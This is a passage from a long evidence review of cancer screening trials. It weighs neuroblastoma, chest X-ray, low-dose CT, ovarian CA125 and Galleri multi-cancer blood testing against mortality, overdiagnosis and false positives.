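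After the national programme ended, Osaka prefecture offered a test at 18 months. *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants in Osaka area* (Yamamichi, Yoneda and colleagues, 2021) reports that 85 of 142,423 children tested positive between 2004 and 2017, and 14 of them had neuroblastoma. Twelve of the tumours were very low risk and two were high risk. Yamamichi and colleagues think a few children benefited but that the test was an inefficient way to find dangerous tumours. They had no unscreened group, so they could not measure whether the test prevented any deaths.

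### What the diagnosis cost the children

Doctors cannot tell in advance which infant's tumour will regress. The German Childhood Cancer Registry explains that surgeons therefore remove the tumour whenever they can. Some children with harmless tumours also had chemotherapy, and the National Cancer Institute lists death from complications of treatment among the harms of screening. A few Japanese hospitals tried watching small tumours instead of operating. This spared some children treatment, but their parents still had to wait to see whether the cancer would grow.

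False positives added to the harm. Only 8.4% of the German children who tested positive had neuroblastoma, so the programme flagged roughly 1,600 healthy children in addition to the 149 with tumours. In Quebec the share was much higher, at 52%. Children with a false positive often needed repeated tests over a long period before doctors could rule out cancer.

Woods cites an estimate that the United States and Canada avoided treating 9,200 children unnecessarily by 2002 because they waited for the Quebec results instead of starting to screen in 1989. The estimate depends on assumptions about how widely the two countries would have adopted the test, but some North American doctors had called for widespread screening before anyone had tested whether it worked.

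### The Japanese dissent

Some Japanese researchers thought the government had stopped screening too soon. Hiroshima University (2008) pointed out that the halt came before anyone had finished analysing Japan's own data, and announced that a new analysis showed the programme had halved mortality. Hiyama and colleagues published the analysis in the *Lancet* that year. They compared children born in 1980–83, before national screening, with children born in 1986–89 and 1990–98. The 1990–98 group mostly had a more accurate test, high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which measures the quantity of each substance.

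Deaths fell from 5.38 per 100,000 births before screening to 3.90 in the first screened group and 2.83 in the second. Diagnoses rose from 11.56 per 100,000 to as many as 29.80. If screening caused both changes, it led to about seven extra diagnoses for every death it prevented. Many parents might accept that tradeoff, so the result deserves a serious answer.

The main weakness is that the comparison group was born up to 18 years before the last of the screened children, and treatment improved greatly in that time. Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma*, used Osaka's cancer registry to measure five-year survival among children diagnosed between the ages of 2 and 14. It rose from 15.7% in 1975–84 to 51.6% in 1985–2003, and then to 77.2% in 2004–07. Screening can't have caused the last increase, because it had stopped by then. The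 National Cancer Institute says that neuroblastoma deaths also fell in countries that never screened. The Quebec and German studies compared children born in the same years, so better treatment would have lowered deaths in both groups.

A second Japanese study, *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* (Hisashige, 2014), avoided this problem. It followed 4.31 million children born between 1984 and 1997 and compared those who took the HPLC test with those who didn't. The death rate up to the age of seven was 45% lower among participants (95% confidence interval 2% to 69%). But this finding depends on about nine deaths. Only 14% of the children missed the test, and 17 of them died of neuroblastoma, compared with about 8 expected at the participants' rate. For about a third of all the deaths, the researchers also had to ask the parents whether the child had been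 screened.

Hisashige also found 60% fewer advanced tumours among screened children aged one to four. But screening had already found many advanced tumours in the screened group before age one. From six months to four years, there were 5.3 advanced cases per 100,000 screened children and 6.6 per 100,000 unscreened, a reduction of only about 20%.

Parents also chose whether to have their babies tested. An earlier study funded by the health ministry found 72% lower neuroblastoma mortality among participants, but its researchers worried that the non-participants might have been at higher risk anyway. They planned to check whether non-participants also died more often of other causes, which screening could not have affected. Katanoda reports that the ministry refused them access to the death certificates. Hisashige considers such bias unlikely because neuroblastoma has no established risk factors,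 but that bears only on the chance of getting the disease. Families could still differ in how quickly they take a sick child to a doctor.

Hisashige also makes fair criticisms of the Quebec and German studies. Quebec's first-stage test was less accurate than HPLC, and the German children were tested at a different age from those in Japan. The German control states were mostly in the former East and the screening states mostly in the West, so doctors might have diagnosed or treated the disease differently. The German comparison with children born before and after the study partly answers the last objection, but it can't show whether an HPLC test at six months would have worked better.

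If screening had been halving deaths, they should have about doubled after Japan stopped it. The National Cancer Institute describes a study of Japanese data from 1993 to 2014 in which diagnoses among infants dropped sharply after the halt, while death rates stayed much the same. In Osaka, mortality was 2.7 per million children in both 2000–04 and 2005–09. Hisashige cites a report that deaths increased after the halt, but these figures do not support it. Further improvements in treatment could have hidden a small rise, but are unlikely to have hidden a doubling.

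### How small a benefit could these studies have missed?

The Quebec and German studies compared regions where families were offered the test with regions where they were not, so the comparison did not depend on which parents wanted screening. But each study included only a few regions, and any difference in medical care or record-keeping between those regions could have affected the results. A regional comparison is still good evidence when the effect is large, and it is hard to think of a difference in record-keeping that would double the number of infants diagnosed with cancer in Quebec without increasing deaths.

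The evidence on deaths is less precise. Quebec's death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 36% lower than Ontario's to 92% higher. The final German rates correspond to roughly 90 deaths in the screening states and 80 in the control states, too few to rule out that screening reduced deaths by a quarter. If screening had halved deaths among the 61% of children who took part, the rate in the screening states would have been about 2.6 per 100,000. The actual rate was 3.5, so an effect as large as the one Hiyama and colleagues reported is unlikely, at least for a test at one year.

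Hisashige calculated that researchers would need 23 million person-years of observation to detect a 40% reduction in deaths reliably. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about four times as many, or some 15 million children followed for six years. That is more than a decade of Japanese births. At German death rates, screening that reduced deaths by 20% would prevent fewer than one death per 100,000 children and overdiagnose about seven.

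## Lung screening trials: chest X-ray failed and low-dose CT succeeded

Lung cancer kills far more people than neuroblastoma, so researchers have been able to run randomised trials large enough to detect a modest fall in deaths. They have tried two imaging tests to find tumours while a surgeon could still remove them. Chest X-rays did not reduce deaths, but low-dose CT did. CT combines X-ray images from many angles into detailed cross-sections of the lungs.

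### The Mayo Lung Project

In 1971 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota began testing male smokers with a chest X-ray and a search for cancer cells in their sputum. The doctors excluded 91 men who already had lung cancer and some who were too ill for surgery, then randomly assigned 9,211 others to two groups. For six years they offered the screened group both tests every four months. They gave the usual-care group a single recommendation to have the same tests every year.

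*Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project* (Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues, 2000) tracked the men's deaths through 1996, a median of 20.5 years after they joined. By July 1983, doctors had diagnosed 206 lung cancers in the screened group and 160 in the usual-care group. Five-year survival among these patients was 35% in the screened group and 19% in the usual-care group. But by the end of 1996, lung cancer had killed 337 men in the screened group and 303 in the usual-care group. The lung cancer death rate was 13% higher with screening, although chance could explain the gap (95% confidence interval from 5% lower to 30% higher).

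The stage of the cancers helps explain how survival improved so much without a fall in deaths. Surgeons removed 83 early-stage cancers in the screened group and 41 in the usual-care group. If the extra 42 had been dangerous tumours caught in time, the screened group should have had about 42 fewer cancers that were advanced or that surgeons did not remove than the usual-care group. Instead, it had 123, compared with 119 in the usual-care group.

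Marcus and colleagues think overdiagnosis is the most likely reason. Lead time can't be the whole explanation, because patients in the screened group still lived longer when the researchers measured survival from randomisation. Length bias is harder to exclude, because the slow-growing cancers missing from the usual-care group might have appeared after 1983, and nobody recorded new diagnoses after that date.

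An earlier British trial, described in the review *Lung cancer screening*, had a similar result. Researchers gave 29,723 men a chest X-ray every six months for three years and gave 25,311 others one only at the beginning and end. Five-year survival was 23% for men whose cancers the screening X-rays found and 6% for lung cancer patients in the control group. The screened group had 62 lung cancer deaths and the smaller control group had 59, and the death rates did not differ significantly.

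### Objections to the Mayo result

Some supporters of screening argued that the Mayo trial was too small. When it ended, it had only a 48% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths. The extra years of follow-up raised that to 88%, but deaths in the screened group were never meaningfully lower.

Men in the usual-care group also had X-rays. In a questionnaire near the end of the trial, 72% of them said that their last one had been between 1972 and 1984. Marcus and colleagues reply that if these X-rays had hidden a benefit of screening, they should also have hidden the differences in diagnoses and survival. This is a good argument against a large hidden benefit, but the X-rays could still have obscured a small one.

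Doctors might also have blamed lung cancer too readily for the deaths of men they knew had it. They would have had to overcount lung cancer deaths in the screened group by 30% to hide a true 20% reduction. Marcus and colleagues compared death certificates with an expert panel's rulings on cause of death and found an overcount of about 5%.

Oncology NEWS International's *Reanalysis Suggests Mortality Advantage for Lung Cancer Screening* describes a different challenge, a new analysis that adjusted the deaths for the number of cancers diagnosed. It concluded that X-rays did reduce deaths from non-small-cell lung cancer, the group that includes most lung tumours. The adjustment is misleading because screening probably caused most of the extra diagnoses. A gap as large as 46 cancers between randomised groups would occur by chance in only one or two trials in a hundred. Among men diagnosed by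 July 1983, a smaller share of the screened group later died of lung cancer (65%, compared with 74% of the usual-care group), but the screened group had more of these deaths (133 compared with 119).

### A larger X-ray trial

The lung part of the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial was big enough to settle most of these arguments. *Screening by chest radiograph and lung cancer mortality* (Oken, Hocking and colleagues) reports on 154,901 Americans aged 55 to 74. The researchers offered half of them an annual chest X-ray for four years, while the other half received their usual medical care. Between 79% and 87% of the screened group attended each round, and only 11% of the usual-care group had screening X-rays.

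After up to 13 years, 1,213 people in the screened group and 1,230 in the usual-care group had died of lung cancer. The ratio of the death rates was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.22). Annual X-rays also did not change the mix of cancer stages at diagnosis.

Before PLCO, the best evidence for X-ray screening came from Japan. *A population-based cohort study of chest x-ray screening in smokers* describes four Japanese studies from the 1990s that compared the screening histories of people who had died of lung cancer with those of similar people who had not. The results suggested that X-ray screening prevented about 40% of lung cancer deaths. Self-selection probably explains much of this benefit. PLCO's confidence interval rules out a reduction close to 40% for people offered yearly X-rays.

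### The case for trying CT

CT can show much smaller tumours than an X-ray. *The 50-Year Journey of Lung Cancer Screening* reports that in the Early Lung Cancer Action Project, which gave the same people both tests, CT found stage I lung cancer in 2.3% and X-rays found it in 0.4%. *Pulmonary nodules and CT screening* adds that 85% of the cancers were stage I and that these patients had an estimated ten-year survival of 88%.

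None of this showed that CT would save lives, because X-rays had also found more early cancers and improved survival after diagnosis at the Mayo Clinic without reducing lung cancer deaths. Marcus and colleagues predicted that CT would find even more harmless tumours than X-rays, and wanted a randomised trial with lung cancer deaths as the outcome before doctors adopted CT.

### The National Lung Screening Trial

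The US National Cancer Institute funded the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 between 2002 and 2004. All had smoked at least 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, and former smokers had quit within the past 15 years. The researchers randomly assigned half to three yearly low-dose CT scans and half to three yearly chest X-rays. They compared CT with X-rays because the PLCO trial was still testing X-ray screening, which would have become standard care if it had worked.

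By January 2009, 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group had died of lung cancer. The lung cancer death rate was 20% lower with CT (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 26.7%). About 13.3 per 1,000 people died of lung cancer in the CT group and 16.6 per 1,000 in the X-ray group. The researchers calculated that screening 320 people, with up to three scans each, prevented one lung cancer death.

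In the first round of screening, CT was more sensitive than X-ray (94% compared with 74%) but less specific (73% compared with 91%). A positive X-ray was also more likely to mean cancer, with a predictive value of 5.7% compared with 3.8% for CT. A health service that chose between the tests by specificity or predictive value would therefore have picked X-ray, which doesn't save lives.

The NLST Research Team tracked deaths among the participants for a median of 12.3 years to find out whether CT had prevented lung cancer deaths or only delayed them. *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (2019) reports 1,147 lung cancer deaths in the CT group and 1,236 in the X-ray group. The relative reduction had shrunk to 8%, but the absolute difference was still 3.3 deaths per 1,000 participants, or one death prevented for every 303 people screened.

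The relative reduction shrank because the scans had stopped after three rounds. In the first six and a half years, 457 people in the CT group and 550 in the X-ray group died of lung cancer. After that, nearly 700 more people in each group died of it, many from tumours that had developed too late for the scans to find. CT had still prevented about 90 deaths, but these were now a smaller percentage of a larger total. The later deaths also added random variation, so the confidence interval for the absolute difference now runs from slightly below zero to 6.8 per 1,000.

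### NELSON

A second large trial, the Dutch-Belgian NELSON study, compared CT with no screening. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (2020) covers 13,195 men and 2,594 women aged 50 to 74, all current or former smokers. The researchers offered half of them a scan at the start and again after one, three and five and a half years. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* notes that the participants were younger than those in NLST and had smoked less. NELSON radiologists judged suspicious spots by volume and growth, whereas those in NLST measured diameter.

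In the NELSON trial, lung cancer deaths after ten years were 24% lower among screened men and 33% lower among screened women, according to CTSNet's *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial*. The trial included too few women for a precise estimate, so their result is much less certain than the men's. The trial is useful mainly because it found a similar benefit in another population, with a different schedule and an unscreened comparison group.

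### Why CT worked

The first figure in each pair below is for the group offered the test under study. The NLST figures are from the original follow-up.

| | Mayo (X-ray and sputum) | PLCO (X-ray) | NLST (low-dose CT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Advised to have yearly tests | Usual care | Yearly X-ray |
| Lung cancers | 206 and 160 | 20.1 and 19.2 per 10,000 person-years | 1,060 and 941 |
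| Advanced cancers | 123 and 119 (late-stage or not removed) | Similar mix of stages | 226 and 335 (stage IV) |
| Lung cancer deaths | 337 and 303 | 1,213 and 1,230 | 356 and 443 |
| Ratio of death rates (95% confidence interval) | 1.13 (0.95 to 1.30) | 0.99 (0.87 to 1.22) | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.93) |

Both the Mayo tests and CT found extra early cancers, but only CT reduced the number of advanced ones. CT apparently found some dangerous tumours early enough for surgery to cure them, and surgeons operated on more than 90% of the stage I cancers in the CT group. The benefit probably came mostly from slower-growing types, since small-cell lung cancer spreads very quickly. Only 9 of the 133 small-cell cancers with a known stage in the CT group were stage I.

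Even a fall in the number of advanced cancers exaggerates the benefit. In the extended follow-up, 140 fewer people in the CT group died of cancers diagnosed at stage IV, but 51 more died of cancers diagnosed at earlier or unknown stages, for a net reduction of 89 deaths. The NLST Research Team suggests that some tumours had already spread undetected when CT found them, so earlier diagnosis did not prevent those deaths.

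Enrolling heavy smokers in NLST made a benefit easier to detect and reduced the number of people who had to be screened to prevent one death, but it does not explain why CT succeeded where X-rays failed. The Mayo men had about the same risk, with 3.0 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years in the usual-care group during the trial, compared with 3.1 in NLST's X-ray group. Oken and colleagues also analyzed the PLCO participants who would have qualified for NLST. Over six years, the lung cancer death rate in those offered X-rays was 0.94 times the rate in those given usual care (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.10), so X-rays had at most a small effect even in heavy smokers.

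### Overdiagnosis

In NLST's original follow-up, the CT group had 119 more lung cancers than the X-ray group, and CT had found 649 cancers. If all 119 extra cancers were harmless, about 18% of the cancers CT found were overdiagnosed. Patz, Pinsky and colleagues (2014) reached a similar figure in *Overdiagnosis in low-dose computed tomography screening for lung cancer*. The ASCO Post reported that this amounts to 1.38 overdiagnosed cancers for every life saved.

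About five years later, the excess had almost disappeared, so most of it had been due to lead time. The totals were 1,701 cancers in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group, which gives an overdiagnosis rate of 3%. By this estimate, CT overdiagnosed roughly one person for every four or five lung cancer deaths it prevented.

Bronchioloalveolar carcinoma, a tumour type that pathologists have since divided into several narrower categories, was an exception. It often grows very slowly. The CT group had 121 of these cancers and the X-ray group had 46, and the NLST Research Team estimates that 79% of those found by CT were overdiagnosed. That figure could be too high, because some might still cause symptoms after more than ten years.

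The 3% estimate is very imprecise. Chance could easily shift a difference of 20 cancers by 100 in either direction, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The estimate also includes only the overdiagnosis that CT added to X-ray screening, which may cause some itself. Estimates from other trials vary widely. With about five years of follow-up after the last scan, the estimated share of screen-detected cancers that were overdiagnosed was 67% in a Danish trial and zero in an Italian one.

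### False positives

About 24% of the CT scans in NLST were positive, and 96% of those were false positives. Over three rounds, 39% of the CT group had at least one positive result, compared with 16% of the X-ray group. The false positives are a heavy burden for a test that prevents about three deaths per 1,000 people.

Another scan resolved most of the false alarms. Of the roughly 17,000 that researchers could follow completely, 164 led to chest surgery and 12 to a major complication. Six people in the CT group who did not have lung cancer died within 60 days of an invasive procedure, though nobody knows whether the procedures caused their deaths. The National Cancer Institute's *Mayo Lung Project* (2000), a statement on the X-ray trial, warns that opening the chest can damage nerves and cause chronic pain.

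Radiologists can reduce false alarms by ignoring very small spots. An early CT study at the Mayo Clinic found spots in 74% of the people scanned. The Early Lung Cancer Action Project counted only spots at least 5 mm across, and 13% of its first scans were positive. A threshold higher than NLST's 4 mm would probably have spared many participants a follow-up scan, at the risk of finding a few cancers later.

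### Deaths from all causes

NLST originally found 6.7% fewer deaths from any cause in the CT group (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 13.6%). *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* notes that no other CT screening trial has shown such a benefit, and that the result was no longer statistically significant in the extended follow-up. Critics could reasonably ask whether screening extends life at all.

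The original result was probably somewhat lucky. The CT group had 123 fewer deaths, but lung cancer accounted for only about 60% of the difference, and it is hard to see why a lung scan would prevent many deaths from other causes. By the end of the extended follow-up, 5,253 people in the CT group and 5,366 in the X-ray group had died. Lung cancer accounted for 89 of the 113 fewer deaths, which is close to what we would expect if CT prevented lung cancer deaths and had little effect on others. The CT group also had slightly fewer deaths from other causes (4,106 compared with 4,130). It should have had more if the scans or the treatment that followed had killed many people in other ways. Cancers caused by the radiation could take longer than 12 years to appear, so the trial can't rule them out.

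### Would it work for other people?

Many of the hospitals in NLST specialised in cancer care, and about 1% of lung cancer surgery patients there died after the operation, compared with 4% in an earlier study of the general US population. The CT group had roughly 230 more operations for stage I cancer than the X-ray group. If the death rate had been 4% instead of 1%, those extra operations would have caused about seven more deaths, offsetting less than a tenth of the benefit of CT screening.

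The benefit may also vary with smoking status and age. In the extended follow-up, lung cancer deaths were 12% lower with CT among people who were still smoking when they joined, but no lower among those who had stopped. They were 14% lower among people who joined before age 65 and no lower among older people. These differences could be due to chance, and NLST was not designed to measure them.

Screening people at lower risk causes about the same harms but has less benefit. *Advances in lung cancer screening and early detection* notes that PLCO recruited participants regardless of smoking history. They developed lung cancer at about a third of the rate in NLST. If CT reduced their deaths by the same percentage, doctors would have to screen about 950 people to prevent one death, and most of the additional people screened would risk false alarms without benefiting.

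People who have never smoked usually have an even lower risk, and neither NLST nor NELSON enrolled any. The percentage reduction might not apply to them either, because their tumours may grow at different speeds. Among women in Taiwan, few of whom smoke, diagnoses of early cancer rose sharply but diagnoses of late cancer did not fall, a pattern closer to the Mayo result than to NLST's.

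## Ovarian and multi-cancer blood tests: earlier diagnosis without fewer deaths

Chest X-rays did not reduce the number of advanced lung cancers, so their failure to reduce deaths is unsurprising. The UKCTOCS result is more puzzling. Its blood-test strategy for ovarian cancer reduced the number of cancers diagnosed at stage IV but did not significantly reduce deaths. In 2026, a trial of Galleri, a blood test for more than 50 kinds of cancer, reported a smaller fall in stage IV diagnoses than UKCTOCS did, and doctors disagree about whether it will reduce deaths.

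### A test that looks for change

Healthy women have different levels of CA125 in their blood, so a single cut-off works well for few of them. If a laboratory flags every result above 35 units, a healthy woman whose level is always 40 will get a false alarm every year, while a woman whose level has jumped from 8 to 30 will be told that her result is normal.

The risk of ovarian cancer algorithm (ROCA) used in UKCTOCS avoids this by comparing each new result with the woman's earlier ones. A significant rise above her usual level increases her estimated risk even if the new level is unremarkable.

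The estimate put each woman in one of three groups. Women at normal risk came back after a year, those at intermediate risk repeated the blood test after three months, and those at elevated risk had a blood test and a transvaginal ultrasound after six weeks.

The scan was meant to confirm a suspicious blood result but may have delayed some diagnoses. Menon and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that most aggressive ovarian cancers are only 0.4 to 1.3 cm across at stage I, too small to see reliably on a scan. They think, in hindsight, that doctors could have acted sooner when a woman's CA125 was rising but her scan was normal. That would probably also have meant more operations on healthy women.

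The whole sequence detected cancer well, with a sensitivity of 83.8%, a specificity of 99.8% and a positive predictive value of 28.8%. For each cancer it found, 2.3 women had surgery that revealed only a benign growth or normal ovaries and tubes. The trial's other strategy, yearly ultrasound, led to about 10 such operations per cancer.

### What happened to the women

The researchers invited 1.24 million postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74, and about one in six joined. Women with a strong family risk were excluded. The final analysis covers 202,562 women: 50,625 offered blood tests, 50,623 offered ultrasound and 101,314 offered no screening. Screening ended in December 2011, after a median of eight rounds. The researchers then followed the women through national records until June 2020, a median of 16.3 years after they joined.

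Stage I ovarian cancer is confined to the ovaries or fallopian tubes. By stage III it has spread into the abdomen or to lymph nodes, and by stage IV to distant parts of the body. Compared with the unscreened group, the blood-test group had 47.2% more stage I cancers (95% confidence interval 19.7% to 81.1%) and 24.5% fewer stage IV cancers (2.0% to 41.8%). However, it had only 4.4% fewer stage III cancers, the most common stage at diagnosis. It had 10.2% fewer stage III and IV cancers combined (21.3% fewer to 2.4% more).

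Ovarian or tubal cancer killed 296 women in the blood-test group and 619 in the unscreened group, which was twice as large. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups over the whole follow-up, was 0.96 (0.83 to 1.10).

Ultrasound screening did not change the mix of stages, and 291 women in that group died. The group whose screening found cancers earlier was almost identical in size and had five more deaths.

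### How many deaths should the earlier diagnoses have prevented?

The trial's counts of cancers and deaths at each stage allow a rough prediction of how many deaths there would have been in the blood-test group if women there had died at the same rate as unscreened women with cancer of the same stage. The scaled and predicted figures below are calculations from the published counts, and Menon and colleagues did not report them.

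| Stage | Cancers, unscreened group (scaled to 50,625 women) | Cancers, blood-test group | Share who died, unscreened group | Predicted deaths, blood-test group | Actual deaths, blood-test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 106 | 155 | 9.4% | 15 | 23 |
| II | 36 | 42 | 32.9% | 14 | 16 |
| III | 255 | 242 | 76.7% | 186 | 190 |
| IV | 104 | 78 | 83.7% | 65 | 62 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 | 76.9% | 4 | 4 |
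| Total | 508 | 522 | 60.9% | 283 | 296 |

(The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding, and because the trial's breakdown by stage omits one death.)

An unscreened group of the same size would have had about 309 deaths. The change in stage would therefore have prevented only about 26 deaths, or 8%, even if survival had matched stage in every case. The 47% rise in stage I cancers has little effect on the expected number of deaths because stage I cancers are a minority. Stage III causes almost two-thirds of the deaths, and screening left it nearly unchanged. The fall in stage IV cancers would also have prevented few deaths, since most women with stage III cancer die of it too.

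Only 13 fewer women actually died than in the unscreened group. Much of the shortfall was among women diagnosed at stage I, 23 of whom died instead of the predicted 15. Menon and colleagues think the cancers that screening found at stage I instead of later had a poor prognosis from the start, which earlier detection did not change.

This is clearer among invasive cancers, which exclude borderline tumours that rarely kill. The blood-test group had about 33 more invasive stage I cancers than an unscreened group of the same size, and about 13 more deaths from them. If all the extra deaths were among women with the extra cancers, about 40% of those women died, compared with 16% of unscreened women with invasive stage I cancer. These numbers are small, and chance could explain much of the difference. Early detection could still have had some benefit, since 78% of unscreened women with invasive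 stage III cancer died.

The total number of cancers in UKCTOCS was almost the same with and without screening, so overdiagnosis, which probably explains the results of the early lung trials, does not fit here.

### Could the trial have missed a benefit?

The 2016 report had given supporters of screening some hope, because the gap in deaths had opened only after about seven years and seemed to be growing. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* found that screening was not cost-effective based on the deaths recorded by then. Extending the trend over the women's lifetimes lowered the estimated cost to a promising £8,864 per quality-adjusted life year (the equivalent of a year in full health), but the paper warned that the long-term effect on deaths was very uncertain.

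The investigators extended the follow-up and changed their main statistical test. The original test works best when screening reduces the death rate by the same proportion throughout, so it could miss a late benefit. The replacement, the versatile test, combines three tests that are sensitive to early, constant and late effects. Changing the main test during a trial is usually suspicious because it gives researchers another chance of a positive result. Here, the investigators consulted 12 independent experts, and Burnell, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) explained the change in *UKCTOCS update* before the final results appeared.

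The change made no difference. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if screening had no effect, was 0.58 with the new test and 0.52 with an analysis like the old one. The late benefit had also disappeared, with a hazard ratio of 1.05 (0.86 to 1.30) from 2015 onwards.

A fairer objection is that screening had stopped more than eight years before the follow-up ended. Of the 522 cancers in the blood-test group, 225 appeared more than a year after the last screening, when the test could no longer help. Those cancers dilute any percentage reduction, as they did in the American CT trial. But the absolute difference was also small. The researchers' model estimated 37 fewer deaths per 100,000 women after 18 years, with an interval from 139 fewer to 65 more. So the trial can't rule out the benefit expected from the change in stage, and it would have needed many more women to detect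 it.

Treatment has also improved since 2001–11, with more extensive surgery and drugs aimed at particular tumours. Better treatment could make early diagnosis more useful, but it could also help women diagnosed late, which would reduce the added benefit of screening. The UKCTOCS data cannot show which is more likely.

The ovarian part of PLCO, the only other large trial, screened American women with CA125 and ultrasound, but used a single CA125 cut-off for everyone. Among 78,216 women followed for a median of almost 15 years, screening again made no difference to the number of deaths, and it did not find cancers at an earlier stage. Menon and colleagues suggest that ROCA may be why UKCTOCS found cancers earlier and PLCO did not.

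### Can stage stand in for deaths?

UKCTOCS took almost 20 years from the first recruit to the final result. A screening test may be obsolete by the time a trial this long reports, as Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*.

In a 2024 meta-analysis in *JAMA*, researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) tested whether screening trials could count late-stage cancers instead of deaths. The analysis covered 41 randomised trials of tests for single cancers, according to The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* (2024). For each trial, the researchers compared the percentage fall in late-stage cancer with the percentage fall in deaths from that cancer. IARC's *Q A Cancer screening metrics* (2024) reports that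 the relationship varied by cancer. For lung and ovarian cancer, the two reductions were closely related and similar in size. For breast cancer, they were closely related, but deaths fell much less than late-stage diagnoses did. For bowel and prostate cancer, the relationship was weak.

Rebolj and colleagues collected 57 trials and were more optimistic. The correlation between the effect on late-stage cancer and the effect on deaths was 0.69 overall, 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast and 0.58 for bowel. The effect on deaths was also within the confidence interval for the effect on late-stage cancer in 56 of 61 comparisons, though this is more likely when the interval is wide. It was outside the interval in 3 of the 19 comparisons with a clear reduction in late-stage cancer, which are the cases where a doctor would want to rely on the surrogate.

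The close relationship for ovarian cancer is mostly compatible with Menon and colleagues' warning against using early stage as a surrogate, because the two groups mean different measures of stage. In UKCTOCS, late-stage cancer (stages III and IV together) fell by 10% and deaths by 4%, though both estimates are uncertain. A researcher who looked only at late-stage cancer would therefore have correctly expected little benefit. The increase in stage I and the fall in stage IV were misleading. Breast cancer trials follow a similar pattern. In an analysis cited by Menon and colleagues, trials that cut late-stage disease by less than 10% did not reduce deaths, while those that cut it by 20% or more reduced deaths by an average of 28%.

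### NHS-Galleri

Galleri checks blood for fragments of DNA released by tumours. It identifies them by their methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on the DNA, and predicts which organ they came from. Its maker, GRAIL, has sold the test in the United States since 2021 for $949, without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the English trial, NHS-Galleri. GRAIL paid for the trial and was responsible for its design and analysis, in collaboration with a university trials unit. The researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77, tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of them, and stored the rest. They invited everyone back for two more yearly samples, and about 88% gave all three. Only people with a positive result learned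 which group they were in.

The trial was the first to use late-stage cancer as the main measure of whether screening works, according to *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*. The researchers chose 12 cancer types that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths, including lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer. Their simulations had projected about 20% fewer stage III and IV diagnoses.

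Galleri was highly specific, at 99.5% to 99.6% in each round, according to *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026). Its positive predictive value was 58% in the first round and 46% by the third, well above the 29% of the ovarian blood-test strategy. Some of the false positives may have been early signs of cancer, since 54 of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round were diagnosed with cancer in the following two rounds.

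Sensitivity was much lower. Galleri found 37% of the cancers diagnosed within a year of the first test and 27% in each later round. For the 12 chosen types, it found 63% after the first test, then 48% and 51% in the later rounds. It also tended to miss early-stage cancers, which are the most important for screening to find. About 39% of the cancers it detected were at stage I or II, compared with about two-thirds of those it missed.

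The main result was negative:

| 12 chosen cancer types | Tested group | Untested group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.30) |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | About 1.25 |
| Stage IV | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| Stage III or IV (main measure) | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) |

(The stage III and stage IV rows don't add up to the last row because the researchers used slightly different rules for people with more than one cancer.)

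### The argument about stage IV

GRAIL (2026) headlined its full results with a substantial reduction in stage IV diagnoses. These were 9% lower in the first round, 22% lower in the second and 26% lower in the third. Harpal Kumar, the company's chief scientific officer, argues that the test caught some cancers at stage III instead of stage IV, and that doctors can more often attempt a cure at stage III. He also thinks the untested group has many undiagnosed stage III cancers, and expects its stage III count to catch up.

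In Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the cancer researcher Adewole Adamson says the Galleri trial failed, "end of story", and the geneticist Richard Houlston says it does not support using the test across the American health system. Vidal's *L'essai britannique sur un dépistage multicancer par biopsie liquide* reports that Richard Sullivan and Christopher Booth, in a *JAMA* editorial, see no use for the test in screening the general population. Levin-Scherz's *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (2026) reports that an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the trial, also concluded that Galleri was not ready for population screening.

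The critics are right about the statistics. The researchers had planned to test their measures in a fixed order and stop at the first non-significant result, which came on the main measure. They therefore present the stage IV figures as descriptive, and the interval for all three rounds reaches 1.00, the value for no difference.

GRAIL also puts too much weight on the improvement from round to round. The ratio for stages III and IV combined fell from 1.19 in the first round to 0.95 in the second and 0.88 in the third. Even if Galleri only advanced the date of diagnosis and left the stage unchanged, we would expect an excess of late-stage cancers at first and a deficit afterwards, because the first round diagnosed many cancers in the tested group that would otherwise have appeared later.

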